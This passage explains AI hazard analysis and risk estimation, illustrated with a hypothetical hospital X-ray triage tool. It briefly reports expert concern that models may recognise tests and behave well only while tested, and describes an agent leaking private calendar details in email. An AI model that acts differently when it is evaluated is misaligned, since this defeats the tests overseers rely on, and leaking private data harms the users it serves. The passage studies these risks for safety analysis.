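| Type of unsafe control action | The tool moves an image to the front | Management adds a second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | An image of a collapsed lung keeps its place in the queue | The backlog passes four hours with one radiologist at work |
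| Given when unsafe | A normal image overtakes an unflagged emergency | The second radiologist leaves the scanner room, where urgent scans now wait |
| Given too early or too late | The tool takes two hours to score the image | The second radiologist starts hours after the backlog has built up |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The flag expires at the change of shift, before anyone has opened the image | The second radiologist goes home while the backlog is still long |

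Each entry can be turned into a requirement. The expired flag, for example, leads to the rule that a flag stays on until a radiologist opens the image.

Finally, the team writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might happen. Suppose the monthly report shows that radiologists open flagged images within ten minutes. Management concludes that the tool has solved the delays and asks the night radiologist to read emergency scans as well. She now has time for 10 X-rays an hour, while 12.5 arrive. Over an eight-hour night, the queue grows by 20 images, or 80 minutes of reading. She still reads flagged images first, so the next report looks just as good. But the tool misses some emergencies every week. One of them is a collapsed lung, and the patient dies after waiting more than an hour longer than she would have before the change.

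No component has failed in this scenario. The tool misses no more emergencies than its specification allows, the radiologist follows the queue, and the managers act on accurate figures. But the figures leave out unflagged images, so the managers misjudge the state of the queue. Adding the waiting time for unflagged images to the report would correct their view. An FMEA of the tool's own steps would probably not reveal this scenario, although a team that treated staffing as a step might find it.

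STPA produces no scores, so a team that has found 40 unsafe control actions must still decide which to deal with first. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to systems that learn by trial and error, describes it as a worst-case analysis.

### Fault trees, HAZOP and bow-tie diagrams

Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study the Minuteman missile, according to *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015). Engineers start from an accident and work down to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". A patient with a collapsed lung might wait five hours only if the tool gives a low score *and* the backlog is long *and* nobody on the ward phones. The low score could come from an unusual image *or* a portable machine. Fault trees show how failures combine, which an FMEA table hides by treating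 each failure in its own row. They also show where a single event is enough to cause the accident.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. The team takes each part of a design and combines what should happen there with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late". For example, combining "more" with the number of flags prompts the team to ask what happens to everyone else if the tool flags 100 images in a day. Chambers added guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Applying "misinterpretation" to the factory vehicle's sensors produced a case in which the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone. The guide words are most useful when a team has run out of ideas.

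A bow-tie diagram has one event in the middle, such as "an emergency is in the queue without a flag". Causes go on the left, consequences on the right, and controls on the lines between them. Testing the tool after each change of X-ray machine is a control on the left, and a rule letting ward staff phone for an urgent reading is a control on the right. The diagram mostly organises hazards the team has already found, but a manager who took no part in the analysis can see at a glance if all the controls are on one side.

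These methods suit some systems better than others. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how an AI developer could lose control of AI agents that write its code. They set fault trees and bow-ties aside because these assume an identifiable triggering event, which may not exist if the developer loses control gradually. They rejected HAZOP because it needs parts with a clear design intent. The X-ray tool has such parts, so this objection is much weaker there.

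### Trials of the methods on AI

For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of AI. The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each. The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, but noticed that FMEA doesn't prompt anyone to think about how people interact with a system, and expected STPA to need more training. One product manager found the methods "so far from where our engineering culture is at", and others pointed out that companies reward product teams for launching products. These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, so they show what might hinder adoption but provide little evidence of whether the methods work.

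*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image system. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA 22 unsafe control actions. For the image model combined with its filters, FMEA produced 14 and STPA 16. The similarity of the counts means little, because failure modes and unsafe control actions are different units, and the same person led every analysis and could carry ideas from one to the next.

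With each method, the researchers found that a filter meant to remove foreign words could also remove newly coined English ones, many of which come from marginalised groups. They knew of no earlier report of this problem. Only STPA led them to a failure in which the responsible AI staff deliver their filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them. Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours. A hospital could spend that much time on a tool that affects 300 patients a day.

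In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then turned STPA into process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems (PHASE), a guideline for people without training in system safety. One of their three cases, which resembles the X-ray tool, is Dutch software being developed to warn doctors of sepsis in premature babies. One unsafe action they identified was choosing input data that already reflects a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model built on such data could do well in tests but raise the alarm only after the doctor already suspected sepsis.

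The sepsis case also shows that a control structure can change while the software stays the same. Doctors who are free to ignore the warning control how the hospital uses it, but if the hospital makes them act on every warning, the software constrains them. A hospital that changes such a policy should therefore repeat the analysis. The evidence for PHASE is still limited. Four people tried an early draft, and their comments helped make the wording clearer, but the study did not measure whether analysts find more hazards with the guideline than without it.

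FMEA has also been adapted to the process of building a model. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, offers a template for this. The team includes engineers from the self-driving vehicle developer Torc and the testing company TÜV Rheinland. The template divides the process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after release, and lists failure modes and possible remedies for each. Two entries apply directly to the X-ray tool's provider: a test set derived from the training data gives false confidence, and a provider with no way to restore the previous version cannot quickly undo a bad update.

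Some of the remedies don't fit their failures. For example, when delays leave a model trained on outdated information, the template's remedy is to check the data for integrity, accuracy and completeness, but a complete dataset can still be two years old. The template also keeps the multiplied score that the car industry's handbook had abandoned. Schmitt and colleagues leave demonstrating the template's benefits to future work, so for now it is best used as a checklist.

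Chambers combined several methods on the factory vehicle, including layer of protection analysis, in which the analyst estimates how often an accident would happen without safeguards, then multiplies by the probability that each safeguard fails. In one example, drift in the navigation software would cause a collision once in ten years. The safeguards are a second collision-avoidance system, which fails once in 100 times, and a software fault detector, a remote operator and an emergency stop button, which each fail once in ten times. Together they reduce collisions to one in a million years, well within the target of one in 100,000 years.

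That calculation is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. According to the worksheet, the detector may share the main AI's weaknesses if both learned from similar data. Without credit for the detector, the estimate is one collision in 100,000 years, exactly on target. The remote override and the stop button both need an operator to react in time. If they are also counted as a single safeguard, the estimate becomes one in 10,000 years, ten times the permitted frequency. Chambers concludes that analysts cannot assume that protection layers in AI systems are independent. The work does not necessarily reflect HSE policy.

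None of these studies shows which method finds more hazards. The closest evidence is a controlled experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, in which 21 students in three groups analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, none of which used machine learning. The experiment measured the number of safety requirements rather than hazards. On average, STPA produced 44% of the requirements and took 116 minutes, FMEA produced 33% and took 94 minutes, and fault trees produced 23% and took 88 minutes. STPA therefore produced about a third more requirements than FMEA but took about a quarter longer.

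Those percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be each method's share of everything the groups reported. They don't mean that STPA found 44% of all the requirements that exist, and they don't show how far the methods' findings overlapped. Each method's average also comes from only three group reports. A comparison in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) suggests a similar trade-off between coverage and time. An extended version of STPA that also covers the development of the learned model identified hazards that the plain version missed, but it was more complex and took longer.

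For a product like the X-ray tool, the evidence favours using both main methods. FMEA suits the provider's pipeline, where the steps are clear, and STPA suits the hospital, where much of the danger comes from staffing, reports and habits.

### Can the list ever be complete?

All of these methods depend on knowing what the system is for, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. The people interviewed in 2022 already doubted that FMEA or STPA would work for such models. A team that analyses one cannot know how many hazards it has missed. Even for a well-defined system, different analysts would plausibly find different hazards, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge about their own results. The list for the X-ray tool will have gaps too, but the hospital knows the users, the patients and the setting, so it has a reasonable chance of finding those gaps by monitoring.

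Analysts can look for hazards in a narrow product instead of the general-purpose model inside it. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA, a hazard analysis method, to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues, although there is no attacker and all three tools work.

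To prevent the loss of privacy, the researchers derived a rule that software outside the agent could enforce: no email may contain details that are private from its recipient. A program then checked every possible sequence of actions, up to a set length, in a simplified model of the system, and found leaks only when the rule was absent. This is a strong result for this hazard if the system labels private data correctly, but it does not protect against hazards that nobody identified. Doshi and colleagues also concede much of the objection, as they chose a narrow agent because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general one.

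One advantage of STPA for open-ended systems is that the team lists the system's actions rather than its users' requests. The calendar agent has three tools, so checking each for the four types of unsafe control action takes twelve questions, whatever the user asks for. This advantage largely disappears with a chat assistant whose only action is to write text, because "writes text when that is unsafe" covers almost everything that could go wrong without identifying any specific hazard.

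A team can also analyse the organisation around a general-purpose model. Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to reconstruct how a typical AI developer governs its internal agents. They found a named role with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to restrict it. That gap matters whatever the agent is doing, although a real company may have such a role without disclosing it.

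A fixed structure makes some omissions visible, though it doesn't guarantee a complete list. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal way to write loss scenarios so that reviewers can look for missing ones. Such a review can only be as complete as the control diagram. If the team leaves the contractor who maintains the image network out of the diagram, every later step will omit the contractor too.

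The remaining option is to repeat the analysis whenever the system or its use changes, which is expensive if experts do it by hand. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, then applies the same method to the tool itself. The hazards included a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that misdirects the whole analysis. A hospital that receives a hazard list from such a tool should ask which model version produced it, what description of the hospital it was based on, and who checked it.

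## How is a risk estimated, and how much is acceptable?

A hazard list covers what could go wrong, but not how often or how much harm would follow. To decide which hazards to deal with, and whether to use the system, someone has to estimate each risk and compare it with a standard. For a narrow tool used in a hospital, much of this is arithmetic with rates the hospital can measure. Many of the rates for the most advanced AI models are guesses, and experts disagree about whether the resulting estimates are useful.

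### The X-ray tool in numbers

Suppose a second, larger hospital buys the X-ray tool and takes 10,000 chest X-rays a month, of which 1% (100 images) show an emergency. The tool's sensitivity, the share of emergencies it flags, is 90%, so it flags 90 and misses 10. Its specificity, the share of non-emergencies it leaves unflagged, is 95%, so the other 9,900 images produce 495 false alarms. The tool therefore raises 585 flags a month, and about 15% of them are right.

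To estimate the risk from these figures, the hospital also needs to know how often patients come to serious harm while they wait, because not every missed image leads to an injury. Suppose 2% of emergency patients came to serious harm in the ordinary queue, and that with the tool the rate is 0.5% for those it flags and 5% for those it misses. The missed patients do worse than before because the hospital's radiologists have begun to leave unflagged images until the end of the shift.

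| Emergency patients | Number a month | Serious harm a month without the tool | Serious harm a month with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Missed | 10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 2.00 | 0.95 |

The tool cuts cases of serious harm from 24 a year to about 11, but ten patients a month now face two and a half times their former risk.

The harm rates are the least reliable figures here. With the other figures unchanged, total harm stays below the old level until the harm rate among missed patients reaches 15.5%, about three times the assumed rate, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the tool reduces harm overall.

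It should then ask who the missed patients are. If the tool misses a share *m* of the emergencies in some group, that group's risk is 0.5% plus 4.5% times *m*. This equals the old 2% when *m* is one third, so the tool leaves a group worse off if it misses more than a third of that group's emergencies. Suppose the ten misses are 7 of 40 women and 3 of 60 men, the same rates as in the earlier example of unequal errors. Both groups gain, but the risk falls from 2% to about 1.3% for women and to about 0.7% for men. The tool could easily miss more than a third of the emergencies among patients imaged with portable machines. If there are only five such emergencies a month, those misses will hardly change the hospital's total.

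### What a clean test can prove

A provider reports that its tool found all 300 emergencies in a test. The tool could still miss some in the future. If its true miss rate were 1%, it would have about a 5% chance of finding all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰), and the chance would be smaller at any higher miss rate. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

The same reasoning works for any number of trials. With a failure rate *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of approximately 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who sees one failure needs about 475 cases to support the same bound as 300 cases without a failure.

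Drug researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. It also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, though the limit is looser because there are fewer cases. If only 30 of the 300 emergencies came from portable machines, the test supports only the claim that the system misses under 10% of emergencies in those patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. A provider that learns of misses only through complaints from wards will find few of them.

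The amount of evidence needed grows quickly as a claim gets stronger. The second hospital would need three months to collect 300 emergencies, and two and a half years to collect the 3,000 that would support a claim of "under 0.1%". A claim of no more than one failure per billion hours would need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through a similar case at NASA. If flight software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the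 first few bugs. But if that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli did find an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait shrinks to 1.3 years. The X-ray tool benefits to some extent, since a computer can score stored images far faster than patients arrive. But a radiologist must first establish the right answer for each image, which limits how fast testing can go.

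The number of tests needed can also depend on how harmful a wrong decision would be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, gives the example of a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. This regulator needs 915 clean tests to rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These numbers are about three times those given by the rule of three, and the largest is beyond current practice.

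A very low failure rate can still mean many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. Suppose a chat assistant passes 30,000 tests without a failure, which supports a rate below 1 in 10,000. If people send it ten million queries a day, that rate allows up to 1,000 failures a day.

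Developers also count zero results in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results in their published documents. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported on its own may be a small number rounded down, and nobody can apply the rule without knowing the number of trials.

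### When the formula breaks

The rule of three holds only if the test cases are independent, resemble real use and run on the same system that people will use. Tests of AI systems often meet none of these conditions.

Distribution shift is the most familiar problem. Suppose a tool misses 5% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest drain and 30% in patients without one. If 80% of the test patients have drains, the overall miss rate is 10%. In a hospital where only 20% have drains, the same tool misses 25%. To correct for this, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes weighting each kind of case by how often it occurs in real use. This works if testers know which kinds of case matter and can estimate their frequencies, which the paper admits looks unmanageable at first sight. The weighting can't correct for kinds of case that were missing from the test.

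Test cases may also depend on one another. If the 300 clean images are three views of each of 100 patients, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases, and the bound is then closer to 3% than 1%.

The formula doesn't hold for attackers, because they choose their cases deliberately. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing campaign in which the first 100 failed attempts help the attacker design the next one. Treating the attempts as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

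Updates are a problem because the failure-free record comes from the old version. Littlewood and Wright studied the related problem of how long to test safety-critical software after it fails during a test and programmers remove the fault. The case for restarting the testing is stronger with a learned model, since retraining to fix one error can change the model's answers on other inputs.

Some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where experts worried that such a model might behave well only during tests.

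### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating risk numerically. The matrix is a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red, and the team deals with the hazards in red cells first. The British government uses a matrix to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks. Some AI developers include basic risk matrices in their safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

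Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Very different risks can share a cell, and a smaller risk can get the more alarming colour. For example, a matrix might divide likelihood and severity, each scored from 0 to 1, into three equal bands. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.35 and a severity of 0.35 falls in the middle cell, which is yellow. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.30 and a severity of 0.95 falls in the lowest likelihood band, which is green. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.12 for the yellow hazard and 0.29 for the green one.

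This example uses the only three-colour scheme for a three-by-three grid that meets Cox's conditions for consistency. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why redrawing the matrix would not remove the problem. Hazards of equal risk lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so some cells always contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Matrices do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a common pattern. Cox found that they can then be "worse than useless", because choosing at random would give better decisions.

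The inputs are also open to interpretation, so two analysts at the second hospital might rate the same risk differently. One might enter "missed emergency", which happens about ten times a month and can kill, and colour it red. The other might enter "serious injury after a miss", which happens about every two months, and colour it yellow.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 such problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. That is good advice for teams with usable numbers. Teams without them will probably keep using a matrix, since they can fill one in during a single meeting. They can reduce these problems by writing numerical ranges on both axes and by multiplying rough estimates of likelihood and severity for hazards that compete for the same money. A non-specialist can also spot a badly built matrix by checking whether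 any red cell shares an edge with a green one, because some green risks are then larger than some red ones.

### Estimates built from parts

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the likelihood of a rare accident from more common events whose rates are easier to find. Its first large-scale use was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts from something going wrong and splits wherever a safeguard can work or fail. The method gained influence after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where equipment failures and human errors combined in a way that had been hard to predict with older analyses.

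The 5% rate of harm for missed patients could come from a small event tree. Suppose ward staff phone for an urgent reading in half of these cases, always in time, and one in ten of the other patients comes to serious harm. The overall rate is then half of one tenth, or 5%. The hospital can also use the tree to see where to act. If staff phoned in 80% of cases, the rate would fall to 2%, and serious harm among missed patients would drop from 0.5 to 0.2 cases a month.

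As with the factory vehicle's safeguards, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the events are independent. Suppose half of the misses happen on busy nights, when staff phone in only 20% of cases and waiting harms 15% of the remaining patients. On quiet nights the figures are 80% and 5%. The averages across nights are 50% and 10%, which multiply to give a 5% rate of harm, but the true rate is 6.5% because staff are least likely to phone when waiting is most dangerous. A model with five quantities has ten pairs to check for dependence, and one with ten has 45. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, which is rarely justified.

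Where data are missing, analysts ask experts. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and revise their own. This makes it harder for one dominant person to sway the group. The experts can give ranges, which can be combined by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to show the spread of results. Suppose experts put the rate of harm for missed patients between 2% and 12%. Total harm at the second hospital would be between 0.65 and 1.65 cases a month. The tool does better than the old queue across that whole range, so choosing between them doesn't require a more precise figure.

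Experts are harder to find for advanced AI, because few people know both the technology and the field in which it might do harm. Touzet and colleagues describe one approach, in which researchers show cybersecurity experts increasingly difficult tasks that a language model can solve, then ask how likely an attacker with such a model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Some teams have tried using language models in place of the experts. Jackson and colleagues consider this promising, partly because some of the results correlate well with human estimates, but they warn that relying on AI systems to estimate the risk from AI is circular.

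A simpler model separates a system's mistakes from what happens afterwards. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, calculate the expected loss per decision by multiplying three quantities:

- the probability that the system fails
- the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation
- the average severity of that harm

One method scores a system's automation from 0 to 1 on each of three measures, which are how much it decides alone, how hard it is to override and how slowly people notice its failures, and uses the highest score.

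Suppose the second hospital lets the tool file unflagged images as normal without a radiologist reading them. The tool still misses ten emergencies a month, so an accuracy test would show no change. But if 30% of the missed patients now come to serious harm, that is three cases a month, more than the whole hospital had before it bought the tool. A formula that shows this effect is useful because many discussions of AI risk concentrate on accuracy.

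Srivastava and Sah's assumptions fit the X-ray tool less well. They assume that harm follows only from failures, but in 0.45 of the 0.95 monthly cases, the tool flagged the patient correctly and the patient came to harm anyway. They also assume that the level of automation doesn't affect how often the system fails.

They have not tested the model on data. Their main illustration is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They assume a maximum loss of $500 million and a 90% chance that a failure causes harm, then work backwards to a 98% chance of failure per update. A single accident cannot establish such a rate. On their figures, stronger oversight would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing would have reduced it to $45 million. The larger reduction from testing counts against their view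 that organisations spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight.

### How much risk is acceptable?

The second hospital now has an estimate of 0.95 serious injuries a month, but whether that is acceptable depends on the rule it applies.

A fixed numerical limit is the easiest rule to check. If the hospital allows one serious injury a year from late readings, the tool fails by a wide margin. But the old queue failed by twice as much, so rejecting the tool would leave patients in greater danger. Fixed limits make more sense for a new hazard than for a replacement of something already dangerous. They also need to specify both the size of a harm and its probability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) explains that two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by more than 50 deaths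 or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Neither definition sets a numerical limit on how likely such an event may be.

Some industries rule out certain outcomes however unlikely they are. An airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, does not accept probabilistic estimates for certification, because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the most severe AI risks, but acknowledge that developers can't yet provide them for current models.

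Another rule, common in British safety practice, is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An organisation must keep adding controls until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would bring. Suppose extra radiologist hours would cost the second hospital $150,000 a year and bring the risk for missed patients back down from 5% to 2%. That would prevent 3.6 serious injuries a year at about $42,000 each, and the hospital would struggle to justify refusing. Spending $10 million on new X-ray machines to prevent one injury over their lifetime might well be disproportionate.

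ALARP is stricter than a fixed limit because an organisation can't stop reducing risk as soon as it meets the limit. But applying ALARP requires knowing how much risk each control removes. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that an organisation can miss chances to reduce risk if it merely follows a standard when it could have measured the software's reliability. Ashmore accepts that measurement is not always practical.

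A hospital might require only that the tool be no worse than the present system. The tool easily meets this standard for patients overall, but not for the ten it misses. Whether it passes also depends on what counts as the present system. The tool looks excellent compared with a four-hour queue, but a hospital that could afford more radiologists should compare it with a shorter one. Advanced AI raises the same problem. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that many developers judge "marginal risk", the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, but choose different baselines. The baseline can also rise with each update. If each version may be up to 5% riskier than the last, ten acceptable updates can raise the risk by 63%.

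Weighing benefit against risk is the most flexible rule. Each month the tool prevents 1.35 serious injuries among flagged patients and adds 0.3 among missed ones, so it appears to do more good than harm overall. However, the added injuries fall on the missed patients, who don't share the benefit and never agreed to the trade-off. The hospital can defend this trade-off more easily if it also requires that no identifiable group ends up worse off, which here means a miss rate of no more than one third for each group.

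Who applies the rule also matters. Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level in nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation after weighing benefits against harm. AI companies mainly govern themselves, and their tolerance for risk is often implicit in their policies. If a company sets its own limit after seeing its own risk estimate, it can always choose a limit that it already meets.

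### Do numbers for advanced AI inform or mislead?

The second hospital can count its missed emergencies and correct its estimates within months, but nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that governments should not rely on forecasts of AI causing human extinction. Its subtitle describes how speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification", meaning that attaching a percentage to a guess makes it look like evidence.

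Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track whose predictions come true. This is a good reason to use numbers for events in the next year or two, but a much weaker one for extinction, since nobody could check the forecast afterwards and a good record on short-term questions may not carry over.

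Most work on AI risk modelling concerns narrower harms, such as AI-assisted cyber attacks. Supporters of risk modelling object that developers' capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things, leave out how likely harm is. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to actual harms. Touzet and colleagues add that numbers make it easier to compare scenarios, find the steps where a control would help most, and state how uncertain an estimate is. They also warn that people tend to give numbers too much weight, especially precise ones.

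Anterola and colleagues show how far such an estimate can currently go. For each type of cyber attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, with and without AI. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. Their figures for AI's effect are illustrative assumptions of their own. For biological attacks, they found the evidence too thin to support any number and gave none, which is more useful to a regulator than an unsupported figure.

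Jackson and colleagues favour modelling but acknowledge its main weakness. Nobody can show that a model of catastrophes is accurate without catastrophes to compare it with, and the purpose of modelling them is to prevent them. Models that cover only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the total risk, but declaring a system safe requires an upper bound. Adding detail doesn't necessarily help, because it requires more guesses and can create a false sense of accuracy.

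They also explain why a poor estimate can still be useful. Two risk models may give very different figures for annual damage but both show that one control would prevent more of it than another. That ranking is enough to decide where to spend money. Releasing a system because its risk is below a limit requires the actual figure, which isn't yet reliable enough for catastrophic risks. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than they seem to, as long as nobody uses a number meant for ranking controls to certify that an AI model is safe.

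Scores on safety benchmarks, the standard test sets for AI models, are even further from being risk estimates. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% test only risks that were already well known and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those justify their severity scale in a principled way. On most benchmarks, a model that gives slightly rude answers could therefore score the same as one that gives the same number of dangerous answers.

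As a partial remedy, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Suppose a model fails to refuse 5% of requests in two categories, and one category is 100 times as common as the other. The benchmark scores are equal, but users will receive 100 times as many harmful answers in the common category. This calculation leaves out severity and assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out, so a buyer who sees a high safety score should ask the provider what the benchmark leaves out.

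## Which controls reduce the risk, and does human oversight work?

Once an organisation has judged a risk too high, it has to choose controls, and some kinds are more dependable than others. Safety engineers rank controls in three levels, called the hierarchy of control. They first try to design the hazard out. If that isn't possible, they add protective measures. They rely on warnings and training only for the risk that is left. For example, a bottle warmer can be designed so that it never heats milk above 40°C, which is too cool to scald a baby. A kettle has to boil water, so its maker adds a locking lid and prints a warning about the dangers the lid doesn't prevent.

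The order reflects how much each control depends on people. The bottle warmer's limit works even when the parents are exhausted, but a warning works only if someone reads it and remembers it months later. The draft European standard that iTeh Standards distributes has a clause on applying such a hierarchy to AI systems. The table places some common AI controls in the hierarchy.

| Level | X-ray tool | Agent that drafts discharge letters |
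|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard by design | The tool can reorder the queue but cannot file an image as normal | The agent can open only one patient's record and has no email tool |
| Add protective measures | Software rejects images from portable machines, the tool passes unclear images to a radiologist, and no image waits more than four hours | A program blocks any letter that contains another patient's details, and a doctor approves each letter |
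| Inform and train | The manual warns that unflagged images may show emergencies | A label states that AI wrote the draft |

Controls in the first row usually make the system less useful. An agent without an email tool can't leak records by email, even if an attacker hijacks it, but someone else has to send any emails the work requires.

*Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* examined eye screening in which no doctor looks at the images that the AI calls negative, so nobody can catch a case the AI misses. Lowering the threshold for a positive result recovered some missed diabetic eye disease with little extra reviewing. It recovered few missed cases of age-related macular degeneration, despite much more reviewing. The study suggests testing other safeguards, such as having the model abstain, which means referring images it is unsure about to a person. Abstaining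 helps only with mistakes the model is unsure about. For example, a model that has learned to detect collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains, which are used to treat them, may be confident that an untreated collapsed lung is normal.

### A waiting limit for the X-ray tool

A maximum waiting time, such as the four-hour rule, protects patients whatever the reason for the miss. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays at a Hamburg hospital. They measured the time from taking an image to finishing the report. These are the results for collapsed lungs:

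| Reading order | Average time (minutes) | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 | 890 |
| AI priority, missing 18% of collapsed lungs | 36 | 1,178 |
| AI priority, missing 5% but with more false alarms | 37 | 1,293 |
| AI priority with a waiting limit | 39 | 979 |

Compared with reading images in order of arrival, AI priority more than halved the average time but made the longest time almost five hours longer. Reducing misses to 5% didn't shorten the longest time, because four times as many false alarms went ahead in the queue. The time limit, which moved overdue images to the front, cut the longest time by more than three hours and added only three minutes to the average. The longest time was still longer than in order of arrival, since many images can become overdue together. Each longest time comes from a single patient among roughly 38,000 with a collapsed lung,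 so small differences between the longest times may be due to chance.

A control that works in a simulation may not work in a hospital. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports a trial with 93,326 X-rays requested by family doctors, in which researchers switched AI prioritization on or off at random each day. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it. Reading an X-ray hours earlier makes little difference if the patient then waits weeks for a scan.

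### Automation bias and ignored alarms

Organisations name human oversight more often than any other control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed AI systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Oversight is nominally a protective measure, but it depends on a person's attention almost as much as a warning does.

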